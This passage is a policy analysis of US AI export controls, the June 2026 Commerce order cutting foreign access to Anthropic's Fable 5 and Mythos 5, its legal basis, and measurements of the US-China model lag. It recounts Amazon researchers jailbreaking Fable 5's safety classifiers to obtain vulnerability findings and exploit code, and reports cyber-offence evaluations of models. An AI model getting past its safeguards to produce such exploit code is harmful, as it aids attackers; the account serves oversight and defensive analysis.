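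The Senate has also passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report illegal chip exports with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, or at least $5 million from a $50 million fine. The rewards seem a promising way to find shell companies, because staff may know who the real customer is.

#### Lost sales

The American chip industry's trade association (SIA 2024) argued in comments to BIS that more than 80 per cent of American chip sales are overseas, and that these sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the Remote Access Security Act would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as abroad.

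These objections are weak as long as Nvidia has other customers waiting for the chips that an operator in Malaysia can't get. Some of the demand will also move to American cloud companies, which can buy chips more easily in the five countries. But the lost business could matter much more in a few years if demand for chips fell or Chinese chipmakers began to supply data centres across Southeast Asia.

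#### Partner countries

The costs to partner countries are more immediate. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said he expected new projects with Chinese links to face months of delay because lenders won't finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centres and a quarter of construction postponed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so the loss would be noticeable but modest.

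The exemption for American companies is harder to defend to partners. Singtel told The Business Times (*US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*) that its chip-rental service serves only customers in Singapore, mostly public bodies and research agencies, and re-exports no chips. Singtel will still need a licence to buy more chips, although its customers pose less obvious risk than those of a large American cloud company. BIS could fix much of this problem by giving trusted local operators the same exemption. Singapore and the United States agreed on 17 November to work on practical arrangements for trusted access.

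A company may also have to choose which government to disobey. *Snap Insight*, by Okun and Viterale, who advise businesses in the region, cites a May 2025 warning from China's commerce ministry that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei chips could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If Beijing took the same position on the November rule, an operator in Singapore that closed Alibaba's account to satisfy BIS could face penalties on its business in China.

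## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the control of model access

The US government can also order a developer not to serve foreigners. The Commerce Department did this for the first time on 12 June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. The department issued it in a private letter, whereas the November chip rule came with published definitions and a comment period. It is still unclear what standard the department applied in the June order.

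### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Both are distinct from Claude Mythos Preview, the April model that a group of hobbyists managed to use. The order did not name the Preview, although some accounts of the order call all three models "Mythos".

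Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get some blocked requests answered without giving an attacker much help. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether that had happened here.

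The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

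Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios notes that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries from its models. The order therefore mostly extended the restriction to people in allied countries and foreign nationals living in the United States.

### Competing accounts of the reason

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Both sides agree that the report existed but disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic responded.

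David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then issued the order "reluctantly". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks denied that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played any part in the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop the company, but his remark is evidence of the Pentagon's attitude, not of Commerce's reasons.

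Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that before the warning there had been no sign that the government considered Fable a national security threat. Anthropic also said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. When it later tested this, several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

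If those results are right, the technique gave a Chinese hacker only what he could get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. An official could accept every result and still want Fable offline, believing that more work on the same weakness would yield something worse. No official has publicly given this reason.

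#### The China-linked access claim

Semafor, citing one anonymous source, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it got in or how the White House found out.

Later reports gave a less alarming account, in which Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get early access, and the administration had approved it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which cites the Washington Post, the company then said it had given access to about 50 more, but took several days to name them. Officials reportedly found that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company with suspected links to China.

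Tom's Hardware reports that Wired identified the company as SK Telecom. SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, so the concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. South Korea's three main operators denied involvement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. By 26 June, Semafor itself was describing the concern as one about partners with close links to China.

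SK Telecom's parent does business in China, which might justify extra checks, but SK Telecom's access does not show that anyone in China used the model. It is also unclear which Mythos model SK Telecom was using, because it joined Glasswing in early June, before Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off the company as soon as the White House asked, before anyone had threatened export controls. The episode may have made officials distrust Anthropic's vetting and so take Amazon's warning more seriously, but it doesn't explain why a user in Toronto had to lose access to Fable 5.

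#### What officials said later

Two anonymous White House officials told the Washington Post that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks. That makes Sacks's account of the order as a reluctant last resort less convincing, although Amodei's alleged refusal could have settled a debate that was already under way.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic says that researchers from the center tested both the original safeguards and the replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's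 own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had considered inadequate, though they may have come to that view only after the order.

Most likely, there had been several weeks of concern about who was getting Mythos before Amazon's report persuaded officials to act. Without a record of the calls on 12 June, outsiders can't tell whether Amodei refused a reasonable request or disputed a weak finding.

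### How access came back

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked what evidence supported the order, whether other public models had the same ability, and who in the administration could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested a reply by 26 June.

Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter that day. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions without a licence. The exemption covered the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had considered "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*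 (2026).

The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first. This was understandable, because officials could check a hundred organisations but not all of Fable 5's users.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Although Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, Anthropic restored it only to the American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June, and said it was still coordinating with officials about its other partners at home and abroad.

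Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable then passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The change also makes Fable block harmless requests more often when programmers are writing or debugging ordinary code. Anthropic made four broader commitments to the government:

- It would give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
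- It would promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

None of these commitments restricts foreign users, and the new classifier applies equally to users in the United States and abroad. This suggests that the government was mainly worried about Fable's safeguards and used export law because it was the quickest tool available. As written, the order would have left American criminals with access to the same jailbreak.

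Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on how much it adds to existing tools. The scale would at least have shown the company and the government where they disagreed, but some of the companies drafting it would be scoring their own products.

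### The two legal grounds

Commerce's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. EAR section 744.22(b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by or for military-intelligence users in certain countries.

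Section 744.22 covers countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadian lawyers and Japanese banks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not identify the military-intelligence use the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the claimed risk, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The government could answer that Russian intelligence might use a Canadian's account. That is a reason to watch for intermediaries, but the same argument could be used to extend any restriction on Russia to all foreigners.

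On the first ground, the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that is-informed letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be enough for section 744.22, but it doesn't show that Commerce met the requirements of section 4817. Commerce might argue that it can impose an interim control before meeting them.

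It is also unclear what the controlled item was. Mayer Brown says that if it was the model itself, and not its weights or source code, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology has to be needed for some other item, and the letter did not name one. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI services in mind.

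### Whether using a model is an export

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The model runs on a server, which sends back the answer, and she never receives the weights or the source code. To call this an export of the model, Commerce has to treat her use of the model as a transfer of it.

That conflicts with BIS's advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote. The same reasoning applies to the foreign nationals in the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough.

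The government's best reply is that foreign users could distil the model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares those answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though skilled engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it towards the source code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary use, but less so for a campaign of 151 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Even then, the export would be the campaign, and ordinary use, such as a lawyer's question about a contract, would not count as one.

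The order had its strongest legal basis where it applied to the few Anthropic researchers who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving someone access to them probably counts as a release. Some of those researchers may have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

Anthropic could also argue that Fable is published software, which the EAR exclude, because it was released publicly. The Harvard essay describes this defence as plausible. However, the defence is hard to combine with the argument about remote use. If Anthropic has not exported the model because customers never receive it, then it has not published the model to them either.

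The pending Remote Access Security Act is also evidence against Commerce's position, because Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked power over remote use. This evidence is not decisive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

### Whether an answer can be controlled technology

Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that the exports were particular answers. If Fable gave a foreign user information needed to develop or use controlled hacking software, that answer might count as technology, and Anthropic clearly sends Fable's answers to users. This theory does not require showing that the user received the model.

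This is a poor description of what Commerce did, because the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models and did not identify any category of answer. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with controlled goods, so Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones, which is again a dispute about the jailbreak.

A future order could cover only specified answers, such as working attack code for certain industrial systems, which would let Anthropic keep serving most foreign users. But complying exactly with such an order would be hard. Just Security notes that experts may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and that the result also depends on who receives it. Sending an answer to a Canadian in Canada might require no licence, while giving the same answer to a South African in the United States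 could be a deemed export. The model has to reply in seconds, often without information about the user's nationality.

A comparable foreign model would weaken the case further. The EAR allow BIS to remove or change a control when similar items are available abroad. If Kimi K2.7 really could match everything in Amazon's report, Commerce would struggle to justify controlling those answers.

#### Other powers

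Emergency sanctions would not have been an easy substitute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers a wider range of transactions than export law, and Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act's Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control under a holding category for technologies it has not yet classified. BIS would have to state which technical features made a model dangerous, so other developers would know before a release whether their models were covered. The control would not settle whether remote use is an export.

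The legal case for the June order is strongest for restricting access to the weights. It is arguable for restricting particular answers about controlled items, and weak for barring every foreigner from ordinary use of Fable.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

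Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also said no existing export classification covers cloud access to an AI model.

The government might have replied that it never told Anthropic to cut off American companies. Legion says in its complaint that Anthropic acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences". Legion also employs developers in Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic had found a way to exclude only foreigners.

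Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to stop. No court appears to have ruled on the order's legality by early December. Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the government could repeat its action, and Kessler's later testimony would help Legion argue that it might. Until a court rules or Congress acts, the next developer to receive a letter will face the same uncertainty about whether the order is legal, and may have only hours to decide whether to obey.

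### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that the White House withdrew an earlier version on 21 May, after the president reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies in competing with China. That version would reportedly have asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release, while the final order allows up to 30 days.

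Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how the review is supposed to work. National security agencies first design a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. A developer can then ask whether its unreleased model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and give the government early access if it is. The developer and officials also choose "trusted partners" who may use the model before everyone else.

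The executive order says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) also found no such requirement. The June letter did not strictly contradict this disclaimer, because Commerce relied on export law rather than the executive order. But that distinction would have done little to reassure a developer that had just read the disclaimer.

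Just Security had already warned about the trusted-partner stage. The National Security Agency designates covered models by a secret procedure, and the order sets no clear limit on how long a model can stay with the government and its chosen partners. A model might never reach the public because neither side decides to release it.

The administration completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News found that it was still unavailable on 10 September, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it had not appeared by 13 October. Conner lists some of what outsiders don't know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a participating developer can also share its model with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, for example, because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its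 release.

Keeping the hacking test secret may be reasonable, since publishing it would help developers train for it and might show attackers what to look for. It is less clear why the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners or a company's right to object would need to be secret.

### Why critics call it licensing

On 26 June OpenAI previewed its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the change came "at the request of the US government". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this episode made government approval normal practice.

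Nobody has reported that OpenAI received an is-informed letter, but the company could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. In July a House member asked Kessler how the government would get the next company to cooperate. According to S&P Global, he replied that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the process in the June order, and that companies were now aware of this. His answer makes it hard to call the review purely voluntary, at least for models with strong hacking abilities.

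The criticism also comes from outside the administration's usual opponents. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours technological progress, had also predicted in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order would create an involuntary approval system. Lawfare notes that people had raised the same concern about the draft before Trump signed the final version.

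The companies were more positive. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Both companies already gave officials early access to some models. The reported approval of GPT-5.6 came 12 days after OpenAI's preview, well under the 30 days the framework allows. If a short review found a serious flaw, the benefit could far outweigh the harm from the delay.

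But an ordinary licensing system also protects applicants, because a company seeking a chip licence can read the rules first and gets a formal decision. OpenAI had to wait for a decision on GPT-5.6 under a framework that did not yet exist, and later developers have to work with one that the public can't read. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly making one political party's committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other's. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and asks Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review.

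#### The autumn accord

The administration later seemed to move in the opposite direction. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a light regulatory approach. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

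In early December, officials and the companies agreed that each company should have its internal team and outside auditor in place by 31 December and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are meant to stop a model from breaking into systems on its own and to manage dangers such as biological weapons. As described, they don't cover which foreigners may use a model. They also don't remove the power BIS used in June, so BIS could still send a letter to a company that had met every deadline in the accord.

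### Sorting users by nationality

The June order showed that Washington can quickly withdraw a hosted model. Access to Fable 5 ended less than five hours after the letter arrived. The order also showed that Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in that time.

Anthropic's existing blocks depend mostly on a customer's location and ownership, which don't reveal each user's nationality. A hospital group in Texas might have 10,000 employees with access to Claude, including 300 nurses and doctors on work visas. The hospital knows their immigration status because it had to check it when it hired them, but Anthropic may see only the hospital's account. Asking each user for a passport would not be enough, because a German with a green card would look like a foreign person even though she is not one under the EAR.

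With several months to prepare, Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify which employees were allowed to use Fable. Screening individual subscribers would have been harder, since the company would have had to collect identity documents from a huge number of people and decide what to do about those who refused. A determined intelligence service could still have used an American's account. The episode shows that an immediate ban by nationality was impractical, but it leaves open whether a ban with more notice could work.

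The government's partial solution, a letter of 26 June, approved named organisations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, so Anthropic no longer had to know any user's nationality. This arrangement is much closer to a trusted-access programme than to the original order. It can work for a powerful hacking tool with a hundred or so users, but officials could not approve every small business and student who wants to use a general model like Fable.

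### What the order may have added to security

It is much harder to say whether the order made the United States safer. Anthropic already blocked users in China, Russia and Iran, so the adversaries who lost access on 12 June were those who had got around the block. There is no public information on how many there were or what they were doing with Fable. Anthropic's later report on misuse described only one case involving Fable or Mythos, and it was a distillation case. This suggests that the shutdown interrupted little hacking, unless Anthropic missed it.

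Anyone the order did interrupt could have switched to GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. An attacker who had found a jailbreak far more serious than Amazon's would have lost more, because Fable and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of Fable's hacking abilities. But an intelligence service that found one would have kept quiet about it.

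The clearest improvement was the new classifier. If Sacks is right that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, the order may have led Anthropic to build it. If Anthropic is right that the flaw was minor, the company would probably have patched it anyway, and the government cut American hospitals and banks off from Anthropic's best models for more than two weeks to get a filter that also blocks some of their ordinary programming.

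## How long a lead the restrictions protect

Filters, chip rules and shutdown orders can delay a rival, but they are unlikely to stop it for good, and many critics doubt that they add any time. Supporters of denying access need the delay to be long enough to use, while supporters of exports need American models to stay good enough that customers choose to depend on them. In 2026, estimates of the American lead ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months, partly because people measured it in different ways.

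### How to date a model

The usual way to measure a lead is to find when the leading models first reached the score that a lagging model has now. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI* that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, Fable 5 had reached 60, so the gap measured in points was nine.

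Even with the same scores, people can disagree about which American model to count from. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). People who treat Kimi K2.6 as a match for GPT-5 will call it eight months behind, while those who count from the release of Gemini 3 Pro will say five.

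For its own estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. It would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed the higher score outright.

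The best score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a lag of four months is worth:

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. A six-month lag would equal 7.5 points, so it fits the measured gap better than a four-month lag does. The four-month figure is more generous to the open-weight models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up.

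Chinese developers publish most of the best open-weight models, so Epoch's figure is a fair proxy for how far China lags. It would not account for a better model that a Chinese company kept closed.

### Estimates from 2026

Two government bodies also run tests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the same two models' hacking abilities. The newest figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

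| Evaluator and month | Models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | Index of many tests | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several fields | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 |
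| Epoch AI, September | Open-weight models | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It did not state the lag in months, so the lags in the table run from those models' release dates.

AISI's range combines two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks is therefore probably more than seven months. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them.

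The evaluators also disagree about the trend. Epoch AI's October 2025 study found an average lag of three months since January 2023, so the gap grew slightly in 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. It had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's October 2026 figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, but the two organisations used different tests, so this may not mean that the gap widened again.

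#### Kimi K3

Opinions on the American lead varied most in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. In tests by Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages and other things users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the lead. Ryan Fedasiuk, who later supported the November chip rule, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

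A week after the release, the American and British testers, CAISI and UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the 32-step network simulation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the victim's machine, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

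Kimi K3 completed the whole simulation in one of its ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which was less than three months older, had also completed it once in an earlier AISI test. But one success in ten is weak evidence, because a model with a 30 per cent success rate would still have about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 could have been close to the frontier in web design but far behind in hacking. The government tests are much more relevant than Arena's to a policy meant to keep hacking tools from China.

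### Why the choice of test matters so much

CAISI borrows a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. On CAISI's reported scale, a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

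GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek solves a hard task 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 per cent of the time. The two look almost equal on an easy test, because GPT-5.5 should solve 99.7 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek solves 96 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, both models scored 96 per cent on problems from a university competition for high-school students, but GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44 per cent on translating programs into another language.

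Developers can also train for tests they know about. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. Using a set that included two non-public tests, CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the chip controls, so it could have an interest in the result, but it committed to its tests before seeing the scores. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 could code better than Opus 4.7, but on CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

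*How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Part of that difference may come from hosting. People running private tests often send the questions to outside hosting companies instead of the model's Chinese developer, and poor hosting could lower the model's score. CAISI dealt with this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results.

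A gap in scores can also mislead readers who treat it as a gap in time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put China 3 per cent behind in early October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The figure comes from one public test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. If the top scores had barely moved for several months, a model 3 per cent behind could still be several months behind.

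Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. It suggested that the lag could grow to nine months but gave no source. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse, and American companies had released new models. The change from October to November is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers had slowed down.

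### Hidden models and scarce chips

None of these tests covers unreleased models. AFPI estimated that American companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. On that estimate, a four-month gap would be six months, unless Chinese companies were also holding back their best models.

The tests also measure what one copy of a model can do, and a government may want to run thousands. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes up 5,600 gigabytes, about the memory of 40 H200 chips. A country with 40,000 of these chips could run 1,000 copies at once, while a country with 400,000 could run 10,000. Even if their models were equally good, the first country could do only a tenth as much AI work.

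Cheaper models can partly make up for being less capable. AISI estimated that a long run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could try about 70 poorly defended networks with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with Opus. DeepSeek would not get as far into each network, but that might not matter to an attacker who needed only a few easy victims.

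### Whether controls explain the gap

Measuring how far Chinese models lag behind American ones doesn't show how much of the lag the controls caused. Suppose the lag is five months. If it would have been two months without the controls, they have added three months to the American lead. But the controls could also have shortened the lead, by creating a chip shortage that pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. If the lag would have been six months without the controls, they have shortened it by a month.

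#### Comparing before and after

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue against chip controls on the grounds that the gap narrowed while the controls were in place, and Lea also says that the shrinking score gap raises questions about their usefulness. Whether the gap did narrow depends on the starting point. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Compared with that delay, the gap was much smaller in 2026. But the model that matched GPT-4 was Meta's Llama, so the long delay is better evidence about open-weight models than about China. Epoch's index shows no narrowing between its two studies.

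A before-and-after comparison also reflects changes other than the chip controls. American developers published new methods or revealed them through their products, Chinese companies gained experience, and distillation became easier as more models went on sale. These changes could have narrowed the gap even if the controls were slowing China down.

The November 2026 rule gives researchers a more precise date for comparison. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now had spare computing power. The spare capacity is a good sign that the rule had reduced rentals. It is less clear whether the rule delayed Z.ai's releases. It had been in force for only eight days, and existing rentals could continue until February, so it could have caused the delay only if data centres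 had turned Z.ai away early. Another report attributed the delay partly to American defences against distillation. Both explanations could be right, which would make it hard to say how much delay each caused.

#### Comparing what went into the models

Another way to measure the lead is by the computing power each developer used. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations and training GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵. CAISI found the two models similarly capable, so DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level eight months later with roughly a seventh of the computing power. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and the figures leave out failed experiments.

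Supporters of controls can say that DeepSeek would have got there sooner with seven times the computing power, and critics can say that it evidently didn't need the extra power. The comparison doesn't show who is right, because later developers usually need less computing power to reach a level of ability that others have already reached, whether or not they are short of chips. Separating the effect of the chip shortage from this trend would require knowing how much better V4 Pro would have been after a larger training run. DeepSeek could test this, but it would be expensive for outsiders to do so.

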